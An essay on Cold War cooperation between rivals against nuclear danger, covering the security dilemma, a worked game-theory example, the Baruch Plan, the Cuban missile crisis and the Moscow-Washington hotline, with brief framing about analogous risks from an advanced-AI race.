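# Common security: how Cold War rivals cooperated against nuclear danger, and what carries over to advanced AI

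## Rivalry and shared danger: the basic ideas

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each aimed thousands of nuclear warheads at the other. They also signed agreements to make it less likely that either would fire them. In 1963 they set up a hotline, a direct communications link between their capitals. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and in 1987 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. Both militaries were still planning for war with each other when each of these agreements was made.

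Common security is the doctrine that nuclear-armed rivals can become safe only by cooperating with each other. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme set it out in 1982. Self-interest could also explain much of the cooperation between Cold War rivals.

Rival powers still face the puzzle of how to cooperate against a shared danger, decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a report from the American defence research organisation CNA, says the United States competes with Russia and China but still wants to work with both on nuclear risk, though the report rates the near-term prospects as dim. Advanced artificial intelligence now raises a similar question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists among the dangers of an AI arms race that humanity could lose control of the technology altogether.

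### Two ways of seeing the same rival

In the adversary frame, a power sees its rival as the threat, so it counts the rival's loss as its own gain. In the shared-danger frame, it sees the technology, or a war fought with it, as a threat to them both.

In the adversary frame, a Soviet programme to harden missile sites against attack is bad news for Washington because it protects weapons aimed at American cities. It is partly good news in the shared-danger frame, because Soviet commanders whose missiles can survive an attack have less reason to fire them at the first ambiguous warning. The political scientist Robert Jervis recalled in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that some American defence analysts of the late 1950s and early 1960s had argued that hardened Soviet missiles would be good for both sides.

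One person can hold both frames at once, which is harder to grasp than a split between hawks and doves. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining shaped American nuclear strategy, gives an example in his 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*. A former British defence minister came to thank him for the book, and Schelling tried to guess which of his subtler ideas had impressed the visitor, but it was a more basic one. The man had always known that enemies can have interests in common, but he had assumed that those interests were separable from the conflict. Nuclear weapons make them inseparable, because the same warhead that deters an attack might also be launched on a false alarm.

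In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a Soviet gain was not automatically an American loss. Both countries could lose together, which gave them something to cooperate about. He thought they shared an interest in making a first strike less rewarding, avoiding false alarms and panic, not letting a third country drag them into war, and perhaps saving money on weapons that would only cancel each other out.

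Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, of the Copenhagen school of security studies, have terms for how governments come to adopt one frame or the other. Securitization means presenting something as a threat to the survival of a group, usually a nation, in order to justify exceptional measures. Macrosecuritization does the same on a larger scale, presenting humanity or civilisation as in danger. Buzan and Wæver (2009) write in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* that the Copenhagen school expected most securitization to happen at the middle level of world politics, where states and similar units make friends and enemies of one another. The national version tends to crowd out the other, plausibly because it comes with a named enemy and a government ready to act, and any limit that also binds one's own side starts to look like a concession. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes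 this happening with AI: once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a nearly irresistible argument against regulation. As for nuclear weapons, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize them has succeeded. If they are right, two governments that each feared for their own country were able to reach the Cold War agreements without people thinking as one threatened species.

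### The security dilemma

Two governments that want only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), with the atomic standoff as his extreme case. Where no higher authority protects anyone, each group gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new reason to worry.

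A country can threaten others without being aggressive. Jervis points out that Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that a navy of that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. British leaders saw clearly that a German fleet threatened them but often overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

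Jervis thinks the dilemma is strongest when leaders do not know they are in it. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any nation not planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that none had, and added a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection would prove Soviet guilt, so Washington would have been unable to tell a frightened government from a predatory one.

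In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two features of the weapons. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. When it is, waiting is dangerous, and even a peaceful state has reason to strike early. The second is whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country that builds only fixed fortifications protects itself without much threat to its neighbours, and they can see that. But many weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt needed them to attack Israel in 1973.

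These ideas don't justify assuming that a rival acts only out of fear. Jervis's counterexample is British policy in the 1930s, which treated Hitler's grievances as limited. That policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but it helped bring about the war that devastated Europe.

### Why vulnerability can make both sides safer

Nuclear weapons made a reliable defence impossible, but this eased the dilemma. Countries rely instead on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A country has it when enough of its weapons would survive the worst first strike, for instance because they are on submarines that the enemy cannot find. When both sides have it, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, in which neither can stop the other from destroying it.

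Jervis argues that the result resembles a world in which defence has the advantage. An attack makes no sense, because the attacker dies too, and neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Both countries can have this protection at the same time, which was never true of naval supremacy. It is also fairly cheap. He put the American cost of deterring a direct attack in the 1970s at under one percent of national product. If one side spends heavily on weapons to destroy the other's missiles, the other can restore its position for much less by protecting its missiles better.

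When rivals deter each other by threatening retaliation, ordinary intuitions about which weapons are threatening are reversed. A system that shields cities from missiles counts as an offensive weapon, because a country that could protect its own population could attack without fear of retaliation. Submarine-launched missiles are reassuring by comparison. They could not easily destroy the other side's submarines, and in the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, so one country could add to its fleet without forcing the other to match it. Land-based missiles are more ambiguous, because they can be used either to retaliate against cities or to strike first at the enemy's own missiles.

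Some scholars treat mutual vulnerability as close to a precondition for agreement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

Strategists in the United States objected that if a nuclear exchange meant suicide for both superpowers, Moscow might not believe Washington's promise to start one over a limited attack on Germany. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this problem the stability-instability paradox, because safety at the nuclear level may make smaller wars more tempting. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, answers that no one can guarantee that a war will stay limited. A conventional war in Europe might have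 escalated against everyone's wishes, and the fear of that was itself a deterrent. This is a fair answer, but it makes Europe's safety depend on the risk of losing control, which both sides had a common interest in reducing.

### Arms control between enemies

Arms control means limits that states agree to place on weapons or their use while remaining rivals. Schelling and his colleague Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* (quoted in Krepon 2009, *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk). It assumes that military relations between potential enemies involve shared interests as well as "pure conflict and opposition". Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

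Unlike disarmament, arms control does not aim to get rid of weapons, and by the logic of the second strike it may even call for more weapons that can survive an attack. That put Schelling and Halperin at odds with the peace movement. They were just as far from the usual thinking about the Cold War. Jervis observes that even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate on some subjects. The new claim was that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. In the late 1950s, when McCarthyism was a recent memory, that could sound like softness on Communism. Schelling and Halperin acknowledged that "military collaboration with potential enemies is not a concept that comes naturally," a line Krepon quotes in *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019).

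This kind of cooperation does not depend on trust. Schelling thought the two sides might find it hard to reach a real understanding unless both openly acknowledged their distrust. Ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass, and he saw the two sides' retaliatory forces as a modern exchange of hostages. The arrangement holds because each side expects the other to abstain only as long as it does so itself. It need not be written down. By 1960, American bombers on patrol were staying on one side of certain lines that Schelling presumed Soviet observers could recognise and monitor.

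A treaty is weaker evidence of shared fear than it looks, because governments negotiate for different reasons. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), they have sought disarmament, stability, or an advantage over the other side, and often several of these at once.

### An illustration in numbers

A small game can show exactly what shared danger changes. Two rivals each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a new weapon or hold back. The scores are invented, and higher is better. The first version has no shared danger. In the second, each side loses 2 points if either or both build. This loss represents the added risk of a catastrophe that would hit both.

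| | No shared danger | With shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One builds alone | builder 4, other 1 | builder 2, other −1 |
| Both build | 2 each | 0 each |

Without the danger, the rivals face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by building whatever the other does. A side that builds gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also builds. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had if both had shown restraint.

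With the danger added, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint (3 against 2), but building is still the best reply to building (0 against −1). Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. A government's best choice now depends on the probability *p* it assigns to the rival restraining. Restraint is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) on average and building is worth 2*p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is above one half.

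So shared danger gives rivals a motive to cooperate, but not the assurance that cooperation needs. Greater danger reduces how much assurance they need but doesn't remove the need for it. If building makes both sides lose *D* points instead of 2, restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/*D*. When *D* is 10, the break-even point is a one-in-ten chance. A government that is certain its rival will build should still build, however large *D* becomes.

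The result also depends on when the damage occurs. Suppose the 2 points are lost only if both sides build. A lone builder then gets the full 4 and the other side gets 1, while two builders get 0 each. If one side is sure to build, the other does better by not building. Jervis identifies this as the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Each side can use the danger they both recognise to bargain, and can gain by being reckless.

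Where the problem is assurance, Jervis suggests several ways to supply it. Inspection lets each side check what the other is doing. If one large bargain is split into a series of small ones, a single betrayal does little harm and is noticed early. A state can also improve its ability to survive a betrayal. In the second version of the game, raising the payoff for the side that restrains alone from −1 to −0.5 lowers the required probability from one half to one third. A secure second-strike force helps in this way, because a country that can still retaliate after its rival has cheated can more safely wait and see.

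## 1945 to 1962: shared danger without agreement

No country had such a force in 1945. The United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had nothing to retaliate with. If the two had made an agreement and one had cheated, the other could have been helpless.

In 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt that nuclear weapons would be a shared danger. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his memorandum to Roosevelt, which predicted an arms race and called for a guarantee of "common security", almost forty years before the Palme Commission made the phrase a doctrine. Roosevelt's main reaction was to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. In December 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a United Nations Atomic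 Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the Commission on 14 June 1946. President Truman had chosen Baruch, a financier, partly because Congress liked him. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction, and that war would spare neither the victors nor the neutrals. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), drew on a report that a group around the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring, but proposed harsher treatment of violators.

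The plan would first create an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and license harmless activities such as operating most research reactors. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch reasoned that an agency without the latest knowledge would fail to recognise a bomb programme.

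Giving the Authority the dangerous work also made inspection easier. Any plant doing that work outside the Authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. But the Authority's plants would stand in many countries, and a government could seize one. Baruch estimated that a country that did so might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

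This is why he put so much weight on punishment. He wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences such as holding a bomb illegally or interfering with the Authority. The UN Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto sanctions, and Baruch proposed to remove that veto for atomic violations only.

The United States would keep its weapons until the controls and punishments were working, while releasing information and handing over control in stages. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

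### Gromyko's reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin with the step Baruch had put last, giving up the weapons. According to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening, his draft treaty banned the use and production of atomic weapons and required the destruction of all existing stocks within three months. A committee would meanwhile study ways of policing the ban. Each government would punish violators on its own soil under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

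Gromyko defended this order at length in a speech to the UN Security Council in February 1947 (*Security Council Official Records, 106th meeting*, 1947). He argued that controls would take a long time to design even if everything went smoothly, and that the United States would meanwhile keep making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. He said a ban need not delay the work on controls. He added that governments had already banned the use of gas and bacteria in war, and that atomic bombs were worse because their main targets were cities full of civilians.

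The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had answered the point about gas the previous summer. According to Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*, a press report from July 1946, he listed weapons bans that had failed. Thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, but every major state had kept researching both.

### Why neither order looked safe

Gromyko's treaty would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building its own. According to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Energy Department history, the United States would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls because American soldiers were going home from Europe while the Soviet army was still there.

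In 1946 Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, because the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium it had. The United States had bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world, yet it was asking the Soviets to reveal both secrets before it decided whether to go ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could withdraw after the survey of Soviet resources.

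Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, which mattered because some American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Moscow also did not expect the Authority to be neutral. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought any such body would probably be American in practice.

In the worked game's terms, each plan required the other side to restrain itself first and alone. Better drafting would probably not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet state's survival.

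The delegates instead spent much of their time on the veto, which was nearly irrelevant. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann both observed that if a great power broke the treaty, the remedy would be war or the threat of it, and no UN vote would settle that. Gromyko complained that abolishing the veto assumed the great powers themselves might cheat, but controls would have had little purpose without that assumption.

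Stalin made some concessions on inspection. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out international control, and Stalin let him propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. At the end of December ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In February 1947 Gromyko told the UN Security Council that an inspection body could take some decisions by majority, but punishment would still have been subject to the veto. Baruch's plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

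### Rivalry, or Stalin?

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of atomic control between 1942 and 1946. His dissertation abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, treats the episode as a failure of macrosecuritization, the attempt to present something as a threat to all humanity. No world government exists to act on such a threat, so the great powers decide whether to act. In Sears's account, leaders hear one argument for protecting humanity from the weapon and another for protecting the nation from its rival, and macrosecuritization fails when the second prevails. The outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each argument's advocates have at home, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat.

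The rival explanation is that Stalin meant to have a bomb whatever anyone offered him. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Holloway reads the cables as showing that the Soviet government wanted to look reasonable and deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

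Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, and that reason for Stalin's resolve is itself a form of rivalry. The disagreement is over whether a better American offer could have succeeded. The early start of the Soviet programme suggests that it could not, but this is not decisive, because a government can build a weapon as insurance and still bargain it away. Sears's theory is hard to test on this case because it includes leaders' beliefs among its causes, so it would fit equally well whether Stalin was immovable or frightened.

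The United States was not fully sincere either. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda, as Moscow was. They judge that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. That seems right, since even without Stalin the American government would have been unwilling to give up its bombs early.

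It is also doubtful how much Truman or Stalin feared the weapon itself. Matthew Rendall, who builds on Sears in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), argues that people in the 1940s did not agree that the bomb threatened humanity's existence. In his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that Truman was only half persuaded and that Stalin seems never to have considered international control. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

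### Inspection and trust, 1955 to 1961

The number of atomic bombs rose from a little over a hundred in 1949 to more than ten thousand by 1959. Nobody could any longer promise to find every hidden weapon, and the talks turned from abolishing the bomb to narrower matters such as surprise attack and nuclear testing.

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed the plan that became known as Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed it as spying. Eisenhower saw the flights as a guard against surprise attack, but they would also have exposed the weakness that Soviet secrecy was hiding and helped American planners choose targets. A year later, American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union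 without permission, which gave the United States part of the openness it had asked for and the Soviet Union nothing in return. The flights continued until a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 in May 1960.

Experts from ten countries met in Geneva in November 1958 to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western experts wanted a technical study of observation and warning. The Soviet side wanted to discuss troop cuts in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The talks ended without agreement after less than six weeks. Each side would discuss only forms of inspection that suited its own military position.

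A pause in nuclear testing was more successful, lasting nearly three years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958, relying on public declarations with no inspectors. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it tested within days, which meant that it had been preparing while its diplomats negotiated. The United States followed two weeks later with an underground test. The pause had held without a treaty for as long as each government preferred it, but Washington had no warning that it would end. After that, Kennedy's officials were wary of unverified pauses.

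### The Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which an American-backed force of exiles had tried to overthrow the year before, and to make up for the large American lead in long-range missiles. The United States already had Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the Cuban sites on 14 October. Eight days later President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

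From the first day of the crisis, the two leaders wrote to each other about the danger they shared. Kennedy wrote on 22 October that no country could win a nuclear war and that it would be a catastrophe for the aggressor as well. On 26 October Khrushchev compared the crisis to a rope with a knot in it. The harder the two men pulled on its ends, the tighter the knot would become, until neither had the strength to untie it. He offered to remove the weapons if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The two men still treated each other as enemies. American bombers were on their highest alert of the Cold War, and Soviet crews were still working on the missile sites.

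The letters travelled slowly. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow in the late afternoon, which was morning in Washington. The embassy had to translate, encode and cable it in sections, and the last section arrived at the State Department after nine that evening, nearly twelve hours later. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, adding a demand that the Jupiter missiles leave Turkey. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that he sent his coded reports by Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. By the end both leaders were publishing their messages to save time. Kennedy opened his letter of 28 October by explaining that he was answering a broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him.

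Meanwhile their forces were doing things neither leader had ordered. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had planned to answer such an attack by bombing the missile battery responsible, but he held back. The same day another U-2, sampling air near the North Pole, lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters that went to escort it home carried nuclear-tipped missiles. In his letter of 28 October, Khrushchev asked whether his side could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber at such a moment. Kennedy replied that he regretted the incident and would see that it did not happen again.

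American destroyers were also using small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board later said that the exhausted captain had ordered the torpedo made ready before others calmed him down, but other veterans dispute this. Castro, a Soviet ally, added to the danger when he wrote to Khrushchev overnight on 26 to 27 October, urging him to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded Cuba. Two years earlier, Schelling had listed being dragged into war by a third country among the superpowers' common fears.

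Kennedy's public reply on the evening of 27 October accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter and did not mention Turkey. His brother Robert, the Attorney General, discussed Turkey privately with Dobrynin that night. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Robert Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in withdrawing the Jupiters within four or five months, provided nobody spoke of it publicly. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. It is uncertain how much the offer influenced him, since he was already arguing for withdrawal when Dobrynin's report arrived. When Dobrynin brought a letter that put the Turkish bargain in writing, Robert Kennedy returned it, saying it could surface one day and damage his career. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

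The secrecy let Kennedy make a concession that many Americans, and the NATO allies, would have resented. It also led most Americans to conclude, wrongly, that Khrushchev had simply backed down before superior resolve. They believed this for years, and Kennedy's former aides did not openly confirm the trade until the 1980s.

The settlement nearly failed over inspection. Khrushchev had agreed that the United Nations could verify the withdrawal, but Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba. The two navies improvised a check at sea, in which Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on their decks and American ships and aircraft counted them as they passed. This gave Washington the evidence it needed without putting foreign officials on Cuban or Soviet soil, a requirement that had caused many earlier proposals to fail.

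As the Cuban missile crisis was ending, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev on 28 October 1962 that they had both been aware of approaching a point where "events could have become unmanageable". He said they should first take up a nuclear test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied on 30 October that the evil had brought some good, because people had now felt the threat of thermonuclear war and better understood where the arms race led. Like Kennedy, he wanted an end to testing, and he also asked for a non-aggression treaty between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

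Kennedy and Khrushchev had known before October 1962 that a nuclear war would ruin both their countries. The crisis gave them evidence that such a war could start against their wishes, and that the other man feared this too. In 1946 neither government had good reason to believe that its rival had this fear. The two governments nevertheless remained enemies. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet diplomat who worked out the details of the withdrawal, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union would never let itself be caught in such a position again, and over the following years it built hundreds of long-range missiles.

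## 1963: the hotline and the test ban

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy gave the graduation speech at American University in Washington. He and his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, had written it without the usual review by the State and Defense Departments. In *Address by President Kennedy at The American University*, Kennedy (1963) said he did not want a peace "enforced on the world by American weapons of war". He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and to the Cold War.

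Kennedy called communism "profoundly repugnant" for denying personal freedom, and he said the Communist drive to impose a system on other countries was the primary cause of world tension. But he also praised the Soviet people's achievements in science and industry, and recalled that at least 20 million of them had died in the Second World War. In another total war, he said, the two countries would be the main targets, and everything they had built would be destroyed within 24 hours. He reminded his audience that Americans and Russians lived on the same small planet, breathed the same air and were all mortal.

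Kennedy could hold both views in one speech because he was appealing to interest rather than friendship. He argued that even the most hostile nations would keep treaty obligations that were in their own interest, and only those. The Soviets were as mortal as the Americans, so they had such an interest whatever they thought of capitalism. He then announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Sixteen days later, with the Moscow talks still ahead, he told a huge crowd in West Berlin that anyone who thought it possible to work with the Communists should come to Berlin.

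The Soviet press printed the American University speech in full, and the authorities soon stopped jamming most Western radio broadcasts. Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, that it was the best speech by any American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he responded by offering to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. By then the two governments had signed the hotline agreement.

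### A written line

The idea of a direct link was older than the missile crisis. Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, suggested it to officials in Washington in 1958. Two years later Gorkin raised it with Khrushchev and Kennedy, and both were interested. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) describes how it then stalled. In 1962 Moscow proposed better communications between leaders, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament, so Washington could not accept the link without the rest. After the crisis the Americans listed several measures against accidental war that the two sides could adopt one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, and the delegations signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June.

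The hotline was a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Neither side had to give up anything for it. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) nevertheless counts it as the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement.

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a red telephone. The technical annex in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963) provides for teleprinters, machines that type out messages arriving over a telegraph line. A cable circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow and could carry messages both ways at once. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' own traffic and served as a backup, which was sometimes needed, for instance when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable.

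The Soviet government wrote its hotline messages in Russian, and the US government wrote in English. Each supplied the other with four sets of teleprinter equipment for the supplier's alphabet, with a year's spare parts. The receiving side translated each message, so it always had the sender's exact words.

Encryption was more delicate, because neither government wanted to show the other how its codes worked. They agreed to use keying tapes, long strips of random characters that a machine combined with the text. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and sent a copy to the other government through that government's embassy. This method kept the messages private without revealing a cipher that either government used elsewhere. The United States supplied the Soviet Union's encoding machines, and the Soviet Union paid for them. They also split the rent on the cable, each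 paying for the stretch nearest its own territory and half of the stretch between London and Helsinki.

The line opened on 30 August 1963 with an American test message about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, a sentence that uses every letter of the alphabet. Military operators and translators staffed the American terminal in the Pentagon day and night, and the two sides exchanged test messages every hour. KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, reported years later that workers at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland, still traded written notes every day with their Russian counterparts, who liked to open with "Dear esteemed colleague".

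Early proposals were for a telephone. Simon and Simon explain that officials chose text because hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation were more likely in a voice call. A leader reading a typed message could consult advisers and think before replying.

In September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into service in January 1978. Under a companion agreement on nuclear accidents, they were to use the line to give notice of military activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misread. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and charts, and the line has carried email since 2008. It was still unlikely to survive a war. Miller quotes the strategist Desmond Ball, who warned in 1991 that the link could not last through a strategic nuclear exchange, when the leaders would need it to stop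 the fighting.

### The June 1967 war

Leaders first used the line in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. The United States was friendly with Israel, and the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria. Over the next six days President Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, exchanged 19 messages. The Russians would not begin until they knew that Johnson was at the machine. Johnson's first reply was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin", because the American operators had asked the Moscow operators how to address him. The Soviet leaders wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* records this story from Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who had been in the White House Situation Room during the exchanges.

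On 6 June Johnson complained to Kosygin about Egyptian and Soviet reports that American planes were taking part in the attack, pointing out that "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had already made the same complaint to little effect. This time the Soviet leadership checked with its own navy in the Mediterranean, which confirmed what Johnson had said, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media.

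The same day also showed that a fast line helps a government little when its other communications are slow. Johnson asked Kosygin to support a resolution calling for a cease-fire and a withdrawal of forces, which would have suited the losing Arab states. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations accepted a cease-fire with no withdrawal. Thompson recalled that Washington would probably have agreed to the version with withdrawal.

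On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, killing 34 of its crew. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet forces could have taken this for American entry into the war, so he told Kosygin over the hotline that the planes were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson called this a very successful use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that Washington had used the line "for the purpose for which it was invented".

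Two days later, after Israel had invaded Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten that the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military", if the fighting did not stop within hours. He warned that the superpowers might then clash, with catastrophic results. Thompson checked the Russian text himself to make sure that it included the word "military". Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* gives the recollections of Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, who had never heard such low voices in a meeting of that kind. While Johnson was out of the room, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested turning the American Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms noted that Soviet submarines would report the movement to Moscow at once, and Johnson gave the order when he came back.

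Johnson made no threats on the hotline itself. Some of his advisers worried that a polite answer would look like backing down, but he sent a calm reply 42 minutes after Kosygin's message. He wrote that he was pressing Israel to stop fighting and asked Kosygin to press Syria to do the same. The two sides exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the danger passed as the fighting died down.

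It is hard to say how much the messages contributed to this. By then Israel had taken the Golan Heights, the Syrian high ground it wanted, and was ready to stop. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, historians who believe that Moscow had planned to intervene in the war, argue in an article for the History News Network that the threat itself deterred Israel from advancing further into Syria. Even if they are right, the threat could have ended very differently if Johnson had responded with a threat of his own.

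### Was the hotline mostly a symbol?

Simon and Simon count 11 known occasions when either side used the hotline during the Cold War. Several had little to do with clearing up misunderstandings. During the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send his toughest message as president, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller concludes that a government can use the hotline to calm a crisis or to make one worse.

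The hotline's advantage in speed did not last long either. By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic messages travelled at least as fast, yet leaders kept using the hotline, including during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, explain its continued use by treating it as a symbol. A leader who uses it invites the other to act as if they trusted each other for the length of the crisis. Simon and Simon say this works only if both leaders believe they are in a crisis and keep the exchange private and between themselves. The resulting trust is limited and erodes when one side's actions do not match its words, as happened on 10 June 1967, when Israel kept fighting despite Johnson's assurances.

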